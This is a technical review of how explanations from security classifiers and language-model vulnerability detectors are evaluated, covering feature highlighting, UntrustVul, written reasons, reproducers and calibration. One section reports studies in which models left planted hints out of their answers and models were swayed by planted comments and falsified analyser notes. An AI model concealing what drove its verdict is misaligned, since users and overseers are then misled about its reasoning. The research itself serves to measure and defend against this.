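In 2018, Wenbo Guo and others published LEMNA, an explanation method designed for security classifiers. LEMNA fits a weighted mixture of several linear models instead of the single one LIME uses, so it can follow a more irregular boundary between "malicious" and "benign". It also encourages neighbouring features to have similar weights, because an instruction's meaning in a program often depends on the instructions around it.

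Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six explanation methods, including their own version of LEMNA, on four neural networks in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one, VulDeePecker, detects vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods, which use only the classifier's outputs. The other three are white-box methods, which use its internal calculations. Gradients measures how much a tiny change in each feature would change the output. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network to divide the output score among the input features.

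The researchers removed the highest-ranked features step by step and recorded the remaining score. They also ran each method three times on the same inputs. Averaged over the four networks, the results were:

| Method | Remaining score (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 1.00 |
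| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The black-box methods are unstable because they depend on randomly altered copies of the input. An analyst who used one to explain the same prediction twice would usually get two lists that share fewer than half of their top features. For the network that processes Android bytecode, the overlap was at most 4%.

The black-box methods were also poor at explaining why the classifier judged a file harmless. They need the classifier to put some altered copies of the file in the opposite class, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. On one of the Android datasets, this left more than 65% of the apps without a meaningful explanation.

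One vulnerable snippet in this comparison shows why a sensible-looking highlight is weak evidence of faithfulness. The code copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50, but VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT0` before classifying the code, so the network's input did not show which size was larger. LIME marked the copying call, where the overflow happens, while integrated gradients marked an earlier call that fills the source text. An analyst would probably prefer LIME's answer, but Warnecke and colleagues warn that an analyst who read the marked placeholders as the two buffer sizes would misunderstand the prediction.

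Fan and colleagues ran similar checks on five collections of Android malware. They classified apps with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, using 295 features such as permissions and system calls. They compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. The average similarity between the five methods' top features was below 0.3 for the same prediction by the same classifier. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against it.

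To test stability, the researchers trained four almost identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. LIME's and SHAP's top features had an average similarity of about 0.85 across the four forests, while LEMNA's was below 0.4. LIME also did best, and LEMNA worst, when the researchers reversed the features each method had marked and checked whether the prediction changed.

LIME was much more stable here than in the neural-network comparison, probably because there were fewer features. A few hundred altered copies can cover 295 features far better than the hundreds of thousands in a large bytecode file. A good faithfulness result for LIME on one classifier is therefore weak evidence about LIME on another, and each combination of method and classifier has to be tested to see whether the explanation shows what the classifier used.

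### Locating the flawed lines

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten explanation methods on seven vulnerability detectors. They used SARD, a collection of mostly synthetic test programs, and BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, and examined only vulnerable code that the detectors had flagged correctly. They measured coverage, the share of the flawed code that an explanation marks. Unlike IoU, coverage does not penalize marking extra lines, so they allowed each explanation at most seven marks and compared it with random marking.

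The line that triggers a flaw can differ from the lines that a patch changes. In a buffer overflow, the trigger may be the call that copies the text, while the patch enlarges the buffer several lines earlier. The copying call appears in both the vulnerable and repaired versions, so it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. The lines that the patch changes are more useful to a detector trained on such pairs.

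The explanations covered both trigger lines and patched lines poorly. On SARD, four of the five methods for graph-based detectors, which represent code as a network of connected statements, were usually worse than random marking at finding the trigger. On BigVul, all five covered less of the patched code than random marking did for Reveal and Devign, two of the four graph-based detectors. Among the methods for detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, SHAP did best on TokenLSTM. Its seven marks covered 9% of the tokens on patched lines, compared with 5% for random marks and 30% for the best possible choice.

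An explanation method can have high fidelity and still miss much of the code that triggers a vulnerability. GNNExplainer, applied to the detector IVDetect on the SARD dataset, had fidelity between 74% and 92%, but its coverage of the triggering code ranged from 7% to 64%.

Pintore and colleagues found a similar gap using a version of IoU that weights each line by its influence on the prediction. LineVul and CodeT5, two detectors trained and tested on BigVul, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but their weighted overlap with the flawed lines was only 0.08 to 0.12 across four ways of calculating influence.

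Weighted IoU can make localisation look worse than it would seem to a developer. If the flawed line in a 20-line function has the maximum weight of 1 and every other line has 0.3, the flawed line stands out clearly, but the weighted IoU is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.15. An average of 0.12 therefore doesn't show that the flawed lines ranked low. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with random marking is stronger evidence of poor localisation because it uses only the highest-ranked code.

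### A bad reason or a bad explanation

Suppose the alert on the customer lookup highlights line 4, which only writes a log message. The developer sees the same useless highlight whether the classifier relied on the log message or on the pasted name in line 3. If it relied on the log message, the explanation is faithful but the reason is bad. If it relied on the pasted name, the reason is good but the explanation is unfaithful.

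Blanking out each line in turn can separate the two cases. With an original score of 0.93, the results might be:

| | Score without line 4 | Score without line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation of a bad reason | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Unfaithful explanation of a good reason | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The tool's developers can't tell from an IoU of zero whether the detector had a bad reason for its prediction or the explanation was unfaithful. The remedy is to retrain or replace the detector in the first case, and to keep it but change the explanation method in the second.

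Cheng and colleagues blanked out one to three randomly chosen elements of each sample that a vulnerability detector had flagged, 100 times per sample. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the changes that turned the prediction from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable" had touched neither the triggering code nor the patched code. This suggests that the detectors' predictions partly depended on irrelevant code. Cheng and colleagues concluded that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, because an explanation can have high fidelity and still mark irrelevant code.

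That conclusion holds if the explanation is meant to locate the flaw. If it is meant to show what the classifier used, it should mark irrelevant code whenever the classifier depends on it. High fidelity with poor localisation is then a useful warning that the classifier may rely on code unrelated to the flaw.

Another of their experiments kept the explanation methods the same but retrained three detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The functions in each pair had the same number of lines and differed mainly in the patched code. For the Reveal detector, retraining raised the coverage of patched code by GradCAM, one of the graph methods, from 40% to 68% with seven marks. Part of the original failure must therefore have come from what the detector based its predictions on.

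Unfaithful explanations are common too. In all these comparisons, several methods marked different code for the same prediction, so they can't all have accurately ranked what influenced the classifier.

The blanking test has its own weaknesses. If either of two cues is enough to keep the score high, blanking out one of them changes little, even though the classifier uses both. Blanked code also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Some reasons for a prediction, such as a function's length, have no location in the code. A highlighting method has to spread the credit for length across individual tokens or lines, so the developer sees a few marked lines and no sign that length was the reason.

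### Why detectors learn irrelevant cues

Training rewards a detector for matching the labels, and any pattern more common in vulnerable code helps it do so. The PDF detector that Warnecke and colleagues examined relied heavily on the number of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in about 88% of the malicious files in its dataset and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a plausible warning sign because attackers often use it, but they might evade the detector by avoiding or disguising it. The detector also used the number of US letter-sized pages, which has no clear connection with security.

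Pintore and colleagues describe a C function with a flaw in a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. A version of CodeBERT trained on the Devign dataset correctly flagged the function, but gave high weight to a harmless call to `memcpy` four lines later. Among 10,018 vulnerable samples in Devign, `memcpy` occurred 766 times, while `strcpy` appeared in 36 samples. The detector was therefore trained on far more examples linking `memcpy` with the label "vulnerable".

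Wrong labels make the problem worse. Pintore and colleagues cite earlier work which found that only 24% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign were actually vulnerable. Duplicates also contribute, because a detector can do well on a test function by memorising a near-identical one from training. PrimeVul was designed to exclude duplicates and wrong labels. Its training set also leaves out later code, so that detectors are not tested on functions older than the ones they learned from. Some shortcuts remain, since a function's length still helps to predict its label in PrimeVul.

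A detector that relies on the quirks of one dataset should do badly on another. Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors on Devign and tested them on BigVul, where their F1 scores were between 0.10 and 0.13. Devign's wrong labels probably explain part of this result.

Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors had learned what makes code vulnerable. They took flawed SARD samples that the detectors had flagged correctly and repaired them by hand, in ways that did not appear in the training data. In one sample, the original patch removed an overflow by enlarging the destination buffer, while a manual repair removed it by limiting how much text the program copied. The seven detectors correctly classified only 10% to 32% of the manual repairs, a far smaller share than for the original patches. The detectors had apparently learned what the dataset's usual patches look like,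 so they would raise false alarms on code that a developer had made safe in another way.

Highlights can help a tool's developers find such problems. *To believe or not to believe* (Chen, Yagemann and Downing, 2019) applied LIME to malware detectors that represent a program's behaviour as an image. For one detector, LIME marked a repeated call inside the part of Adobe Reader that processes TIFF images. The researchers found this pattern in every trace of that malware family and in none of the harmless traces, and it matched a known exploit. For another detector, LIME marked calls for encryption and web communication. Malware often uses these to contact its operators, but ordinary browsers use them too, so the researchers concluded that their harmless training samples might lack such software. An analyst who saw only one alert could easily have accepted these calls as good evidence of malware.

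### UntrustVul

Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, built a tool that tries to detect bad highlights automatically. Their main example is a C function called `vrrp_print_data`, which opens a file and writes data to it. The flaw is on line 7, where the program opens the file without checking whether its name is a link to some other file. LineVul correctly flags the function with a confidence of nearly 100%, but its attention weights mostly fall elsewhere:

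| Line | What the code does | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares the function | 13% |
| 3 | Tests a condition | 6% |
| 4–5 | Log an error message | 45% |
| 7 | Opens the file (the flaw) | 8% |
| 8 | Writes the data | 19% |
| 9 | Closes the file | 4% |

A developer who started with the most heavily marked lines would read an error message unrelated to the flaw. Another detector, SVulD, flagged the same function with a slightly lower confidence of 94% and gave line 7 the most weight, 32%.

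The same pattern appeared across four detectors on BigVul, where the confidence of correct flags was only weakly correlated with the IoU of their highlights. The rank correlation was 0.11 for SVulD and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other three (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). A developer therefore can't use a high confidence score to tell which highlights point to the flaw.

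UntrustVul has no information about where the flaw is. It looks for marked lines that are unlikely to have anything to do with a vulnerability. A line counts as irrelevant if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't resemble lines that were vulnerable in the past.
- It doesn't affect any marked line that does resemble them, either by controlling whether that line runs or by changing data that the line uses.

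For the first condition, three language models for code vote on each line. Their training data consisted of about 26,000 vulnerable lines from BigVul and harmless lines that looked clearly different. For the second, a program-analysis tool builds a graph of how the lines depend on one another.

UntrustVul then scores the whole highlight by adding up what each line contributes. A line that resembles past vulnerabilities contributes its own weight. A line that affects such a line contributes (*s* + *n*) / (1 + *d*), where *s* is its own weight, *n* is the weight of the nearest such line it affects, and *d* is the number of steps between them. Irrelevant lines contribute nothing. In LineVul's highlight, line 7 contributes 0.08. Line 3 determines whether line 7 runs, so it contributes (0.06 + 0.08) / 2, or 0.07. The total is 0.15, a low score. With SVulD's weights of 0.32 for line 7 and 0.13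 for line 3, the same calculation gives about 0.55.

The researchers tested UntrustVul on 115,000 correct flags from four detectors and four datasets. They called a flag untrustworthy if the intersection over union (IoU) between its highlighted lines and the known flawed lines was 0.5 or less. By that standard, 64% to 93% of flags on the three datasets of real vulnerabilities were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset.

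UntrustVul identified untrustworthy flags with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.91 in the main results. These scores look better than they are because most flags were untrustworthy. If 90% of flags are untrustworthy, a program that called every flag untrustworthy would have an F1 of about 0.95. The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the chance that UntrustVul scores a randomly chosen trustworthy flag higher than a randomly chosen untrustworthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. UntrustVul's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.88, compared with 0.28 to 0.60 for the detector's confidence. UntrustVul can distinguish trustworthy flags from untrustworthy ones fairly well, but it makes many mistakes.

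It can also help improve detectors. The researchers retrained three models after inserting the irrelevant lines into the training code as dead code, which never runs, so that those lines would no longer predict the label. On PrimeVul, the F1 of one model, UniXcoder, rose from 0.28 to 0.38, but its average IoU rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, and its highlights still missed most of the flawed code.

### Whether a poor highlight reveals a false alarm

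Tung and colleagues suggest that developers could spend less effort on alerts that UntrustVul labels untrustworthy, or even discard them. But they studied only alerts that correctly flag a vulnerable function, and defined the untrustworthy ones as those that highlight irrelevant lines. Discarding any alert in their test set, such as LineVul's on `vrrp_print_data`, would therefore mean ignoring a vulnerable function.

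Their results still limit how much a poor highlight could lower the chance that an alert is real. At least 64% of the correct flags on real code had poor highlights by the IoU standard. Even if every false alarm had one too, poor highlights would be at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times, as common among false alarms as among real alerts. An alert that started with a 30% chance of being real would still have about a 22% chance after the developer saw a poor highlight. In the earlier example with a one-hour check, the developer could justify dismissing such an alert unchecked only if poor explanations were about 85 times as common among false alarms as among real alerts. Better detectors or a more lenient standard could raise the ratio of 1.6, but it would have to be more than 50 times as high.

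A good highlight could be more informative, because good highlights were uncommon even among correct flags. If they were much rarer among false alarms, one would be strong evidence that an alert is real. The results for correct flags don't show whether they are, and they may not be, because a false alarm can highlight a database command that would be dangerous if its input were not already safe. UntrustVul would probably classify that line as relevant, since it resembles lines that were vulnerable in the past.

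Testing whether highlights help distinguish correct flags from false alarms would require highlights from both. Researchers can't use IoU for this comparison because a harmless function has no flawed lines for the highlights to match. UntrustVul's score doesn't require the location of a flaw, so they could calculate it for every alert a detector raises and check whether false alarms score lower. Alternatively, they could ask security experts to rate the highlights without telling them which alerts are real.

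Research on written explanations has mostly left the same gap. *DREA* (2026) checks whether a language model's stated reason matches the documented vulnerability, but only for vulnerable code that the model flagged correctly. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) comes closer by comparing explanation quality with detection quality across several language models. The models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities also made more errors in their explanations. GPT-4.1 Mini received the lowest mark for correctness in 6.8% of evaluations, compared with 1.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This could help a team choose between models, but it doesn't show that a given model's badly explained alerts are more likely to be false than its other alerts.

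## Tests of written explanations and of evidence that can be re-run

A written explanation is unfaithful if it misreports how the model reached its verdict, and unsupported if the code does not bear out its claims. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a language model could flag a function because of its name but cite a real flaw in the code as the reason, or it could accurately report that it relied on a comment that no longer matches the code.

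### Whether a written reason reports how the model decided

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each to fit the text so far. If it gives its verdict first, it then writes reasons that fit the verdict. Many tools therefore have the model reason before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the model may settle on an answer early and write the rest of its reasoning to match. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found this pattern when they measured models' internal activity during reasoning.

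Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a misleading hint. For example, they might add a note to an exam question that a professor favours answer B, which is wrong. If the model answers B, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left such hints out of their explanations.

Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. These models produce a long passage of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user, and the hint appeared in them as follows:

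| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about 67% of cases. This varied widely by model. The hint appeared in none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers, though it appeared in the reasoning 93% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

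The exact percentages are uncertain. Young counted a mention whenever a text contained certain keywords, such as "professor" or "source". This method can miss paraphrases and count unrelated uses of those words. A model might also have chosen some of the hinted answers without the hint. In a companion study, Young found that changing only the scoring method could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

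Source code often contains similar hints, such as comments, authors' names and the results of earlier scans. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added such hints to functions from PrimeVul, including notes that an automated analysis had marked a function as safe. The hints influenced the verdicts of all eight language models tested. If a model's verdict depends on such a note but its explanation discusses only the code, the developer can't tell from the explanation that the note affected the verdict.

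Training may contribute to the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which training that rewarded only correct final answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

### Whether the code supports the reason

As Fok and Weld argue, an unfaithful explanation can still help with a single alert if the developer can check its claims against the code. It helps most if those claims are true.

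Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, compared explanations from ten language models with the documented causes of 114 real vulnerabilities. Each model gave a verdict on the vulnerable code and on the repaired version, and stated the cause of any flaw it reported. GPT-5 then judged whether the stated cause matched the documented one, and its judgements agreed with human experts' about 95% of the time. The reasoning was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts.

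In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which `strncpy`, which copies text, reads past the end of its source. But the explanation attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described using `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would probably change the wrong call and leave the flaw in place.

Several of those ten models were old by 2026, but newer models make similar mistakes. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemma 4 on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. All the flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory that it has already released. A simplified version of their main example is:

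```c
1  cache_remove(cache, key);      /* removes entry e */
2  if (--e->refs == 0) {
3      free(e->name);
4      free(e);
5      audit_log(key, e->name);
6  }
```

Line 5 reads `e->name` after lines 3 and 4 have released it. The language model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation relied on an outdated comment in line 1. According to the explanation, `cache_remove` releases `e`, which would make line 2 the error, but that function only removes the key from an index. A second language model that judged the explanation also missed the mistake. Running the program with a memory checker would expose the mistake by reporting the read in line 5.

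Two security experts read every response. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with claims that were fabricated or impossible to verify from the code. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as records of past vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The two GPT models hardly ever did this, but they also made assumptions about code they had not seen. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of responses relied on unverifiable claims about other functions or a project's conventions. An agent with access to the whole project could look those functions up, so this problem may be smaller in the commercial tools of 2026.

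Hu and colleagues also built an auditing tool that makes the model record its reasoning in a fixed form, listing where the program allocates, releases and uses each piece of memory. The tool then compares each entry with the code. Using it, they found that flawed reasoning was as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

This result bears on the premise that good reasons go with correct predictions. If a flaw is equally common in explanations of real and false alerts, a developer who finds it learns nothing about whether the alert is real. Hu and colleagues compared correct with incorrect verdicts rather than real with false alerts, so the ratio for alerts alone could differ. Still, in their test, a developer who dismissed every alert with a flawed explanation would have dismissed many real vulnerabilities.

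### Whether better evidence improves the explanation

Perhaps a model would explain a flaw better if it received the right line and the right type of flaw to begin with. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, tested this with a chain of three models for C and C++ code:

1. UniXCoder predicts whether a function is vulnerable and what type of flaw it has.
2. If UniXCoder flags the function, CodeT5 writes out the line it predicts to be flawed. About 91% of the time, this text does not exactly match any line in the function, so the system substitutes the most similar real line.
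3. Qwen2.5-Coder receives the function and the evidence from the earlier steps, and writes an explanation with a cause and a suggested repair.

Le and Huynh chose 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of flaw. For each function, the third model wrote four explanations, each based on a different amount of evidence. Two raters scored all 200 explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities and recorded whether each contained an unsupported claim. The explanations had no labels showing which evidence the model had received, but the raters could often tell from the text whether the model had been given a line or a type of flaw.

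| Evidence the model received | Cause | Support from the code | Type of flaw | Repair | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, correct line and correct type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

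The predicted line improved the support score, but adding the predicted type had no measurable benefit. Supplying the correct line and type raised the support and type scores further. The cause score rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant after Le and Huynh corrected for multiple comparisons. Even with correct evidence, 87% of the explanations contained an unsupported claim.

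A typical explanation in the last row pointed to the right line but misdescribed its flaw. A developer who checked only whether the line existed and looked relevant could easily have believed the incorrect description.

The 87% figure is a poor guide to commercial tools because the model that wrote the explanations has only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in those tools. The raters also agreed only moderately on what counted as an unsupported claim. All 50 functions were vulnerable, so the experiment can't show whether explanations of false alarms look worse than explanations of real flaws.

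Le and Huynh also tested the chain's first step, the detector, on code written later than the code used to set its alert threshold. About 3.4% of the functions were vulnerable, and the detector flagged none of them in any of five runs, yet its accuracy was 96.6%. It still tended to score vulnerable functions higher than harmless ones, but their scores no longer reached the threshold. It flagged about two in every 10,000 harmless functions, so any explanations the chain then wrote would have been for false alarms.

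### How language models treat another tool's findings

Many tools pass a static analyser's findings to a language model, which may repeat them in its explanation as facts. *Trusting the Tool* examines what happens when those findings are false. The researchers wrote an analyser that produces notes about C and C++ functions, and applied it to 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. They then falsified some of the notes in two ways:

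- A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked.
- A false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked a check it contained.

A careful reader of the function could refute either kind. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line contains only `return -1;`.

Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits. DeepSeek's model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The researchers later tested seven models, four of which lost between 13 and 19 percentage points in the same comparison. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. With false alarms, deepseek-chat even cleared more of the repaired functions (79%) than with true notes (67%).

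One explanation, suggested by the models' answers, is that they often accepted false assurances without checking them. DeepSeek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers, typically after finding the check that was supposed to be missing. It disputed the false assurance in only 28%, and more often repeated it as fact and moved on to another part of the function. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was usually able to spot a false assurance when told to check. In the same test it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success against false alarms came from a general tendency to reject warnings.

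Not every model behaved this way. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms, and kimi-k2.6 flagged most functions whatever the notes contained. Telling the model to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. A separate checking step worked better. When deepseek-chat first checked every note and then saw a list of the ones it had refuted, its accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on new functions. Qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but this gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

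The researchers made up the false notes, and real analysers make different mistakes, so the effect in a working product could be larger or smaller. The result is still a reason for practitioners to check reassuring statements in an explanation, such as a claim that line 12 limits the length of the input. The model may have copied the claim from another tool without checking it, and if it is false, a developer who believes it will dismiss a real flaw.

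### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

Reassuring claims are also harder to prove. A developer can confirm that the customer lookup is vulnerable with one call that returns the whole customer list, but dismissing the alert requires an argument that no possible call could do so.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes a flaw in an Android sound driver. The driver receives a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it to control how far a loop runs through an array with 16 places. This check does not make the loop safe, because the number has 64 bits and the driver copies it into a variable that holds only 32. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16, but its lowest 32 bits represent 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array. Both a language-model filter and human reviewers had overlooked this flaw.

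The paper presents a system called EVIDENT, in which a language model prepares the analysis but does not decide the result. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the warning and the surrounding code, and writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions the driver needs and then calls it.
2. The harness must allow each relevant number to take any value its type permits. A model might otherwise limit the number in the sound driver to between 0 and 16, which is reasonable for normal use but excludes the attack.
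3. Automatic checks look for mistakes that could hide the error, such as a restricted input or a harness that never reaches the suspect line. If a check fails, the model can revise the harness.
4. Frama-C/Eva, a conventional static analyser, calculates which values the variables could take across all executions of the harness.
5. EVIDENT discards the warning only if the harness passes the checks and Eva rules out the error. It keeps every other warning for a person to inspect.

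This is the cautious system from the earlier comparison on 200 driver warnings. The researchers compared it with BugLens, a language-model filter for such warnings, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the whole source code. They also ran Codex with added instructions to avoid missing real bugs. All four used GPT-5.5.

| | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Confirmed bugs discarded (of 40) | Share of discarded warnings that were real |
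|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 (45%) | 12.7% |
| Codex with cautious instructions | 123 | 11 (27.5%) | 8.2% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 (35%) | 9.9% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 0% |

Before filtering, 20% of the warnings were real. Among the warnings that the language models discarded, 8% to 13% were real. In the earlier example with a one-hour check, dismissing an alert unchecked made sense only if its chance of being real was below 0.5%. By that standard, a language model's judgement that a warning is false is useful for deciding which warnings to check first, but does not justify skipping the check.

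Variations on EVIDENT show which parts of its design matter. In one, the model chose the input ranges itself and nothing checked the harness, and the system discarded nine confirmed bugs. In another, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results but made the final decision, and it discarded four. In three of those four cases, it had reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 confirmed bugs, which is encouraging, but a system that misses 7% of bugs would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. All but one of those bugs came from the same detector, and all the code came from Android drivers. The checks also can't guarantee that a harness includes every dangerous execution of the original program. EVIDENT errs toward keeping warnings, and 58 of the 98 it kept were false alarms. Each warning took about ten minutes to analyse and cost about $0.50 in model usage.

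### Proof of a vulnerability in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, based its scoring on evidence that the organisers could run. To earn points for discovering a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that made the program crash or otherwise end abnormally. An explanation alone earned no discovery points. The fault also had to lie in the project's code and not in the harness that fed it the input (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*).

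In the final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted most of the flaws. Under the scoring described in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a proof earned one or two points and a working repair three to six, because a repair saves developers more time. A correct verdict on a static analyser's report earned at most one point. Systems also lost part of their score if too many of their submissions were wrong.

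In the semifinal, a system had to supply its own proof for any flaw it repaired. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing code but poor at finding inputs that triggered flaws. In the final, the organisers tested every repair against the proofs from all the teams, so a system could earn points for repairing a flaw it had not managed to trigger. Three teams attempted such repairs, since some flaws are easy to recognise in the code but difficult to trigger.

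The organisers also sent out 13 static-analysis reports without proofs, eight valid and five invalid. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, and Trail of Bits, which came second, built systems that confirmed a report only if it matched an input that had already caused a crash, and otherwise gave no verdict. This was sensible because a missing proof was weak evidence that a report was false. Team Atlanta's system found 43 of the 70 flaws in the final, according to Kim and colleagues, who built it, so it had no proof for 27 real flaws.

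### What a reproducer leaves open

A reproducer lets a developer check a claim by running a command. This is the kind of easily verified evidence that Fok and Weld favour, and some open-source maintainers now demand it with every report. But a reproducer shows only what happens under the conditions it sets up, which may be unrealistic.

Sometimes a defect in the harness causes the crash. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) contacted the maintainers of 50 projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, and offered to send them AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. The maintainers' main concern was trust, because earlier tools had sent them many reports with convincing records of crashes that were caused by harness defects. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), at least 94% of the crashes from each of three earlier harness generators were false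 positives. FuzzAgent reduced the rate to about 20% by having an AI agent investigate each crash. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the agent missed a documented rule for calling the library, or had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

A working harness can also exercise code in a way that no attacker could. For example, a harness that calls the customer lookup directly with hostile text can retrieve the whole customer list, even if every real caller takes the name from a fixed set. A reproducer that starts from a public entry point, such as the website's search box, is much stronger evidence because its input goes through any checks along the way. EVIDENT has a similar limit, since it tests whether an error can occur in the code but not whether an attacker could exploit it.

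Many flaws do not cause a crash. When an attacker uses the customer lookup to steal the customer list, the program runs normally. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of 77 challenges for bug-finding models, counts only inputs that make the program end abnormally. Forty-five of the challenges involve memory errors, and the rest involve problems such as uncaught exceptions and failed internal checks.

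To reproduce a flaw that causes no crash, somebody has to specify what the program should have done. For the customer lookup, a developer could write a test requiring that a search for `' OR '1'='1` return no customers, and the test would fail until they repaired the function. Testing tools include ready-made detectors for some common flaws of this type, and the AI Cyber Challenge was able to include command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run commands of their choice. But a general tool can't detect that a page wrongly shows one employee's salary to another without information about who may see what.

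Developers can rerun a reproducer after a repair, but the result is similarly limited. If the input no longer causes a crash, the repair has blocked that input, but another input might still trigger the same flaw. Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge therefore tested their repairs against several inputs before submitting them, and two also ran a short automated search for new ones.

A failed attempt to reproduce an alert lowers the chance that it is real, but often not by much. Suppose an agent can reproduce 61% of real flaws, the share that the winning system found in the final, and never appears to reproduce a false one. If it fails to reproduce an alert that had a 30% chance of being real, the chance falls to (0.30 × 0.39) / (0.30 × 0.39 + 0.70), or about 14%. With the costs in the earlier example, the developer should still check the alert.

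## Tests of confidence scores

A confidence score takes less effort to use than any other explanation because it is a single number. If the score were the true chance that an alert is real, the practitioner could apply the decision rule directly. In the earlier example with a one-hour check, they would act on alerts with scores above 0.9, dismiss those below 0.005 and check the rest. For this to work, the scores must match how often the alerts are correct, and they must differ enough between real and false alerts that some fall outside the range where checking is best.

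### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration means comparing a classifier's scores with how often it is right. Few predictions have exactly the same score, so researchers group them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a scanner raises 100 alerts:

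| Scores in the bin | Alerts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.17. The scanner is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin.

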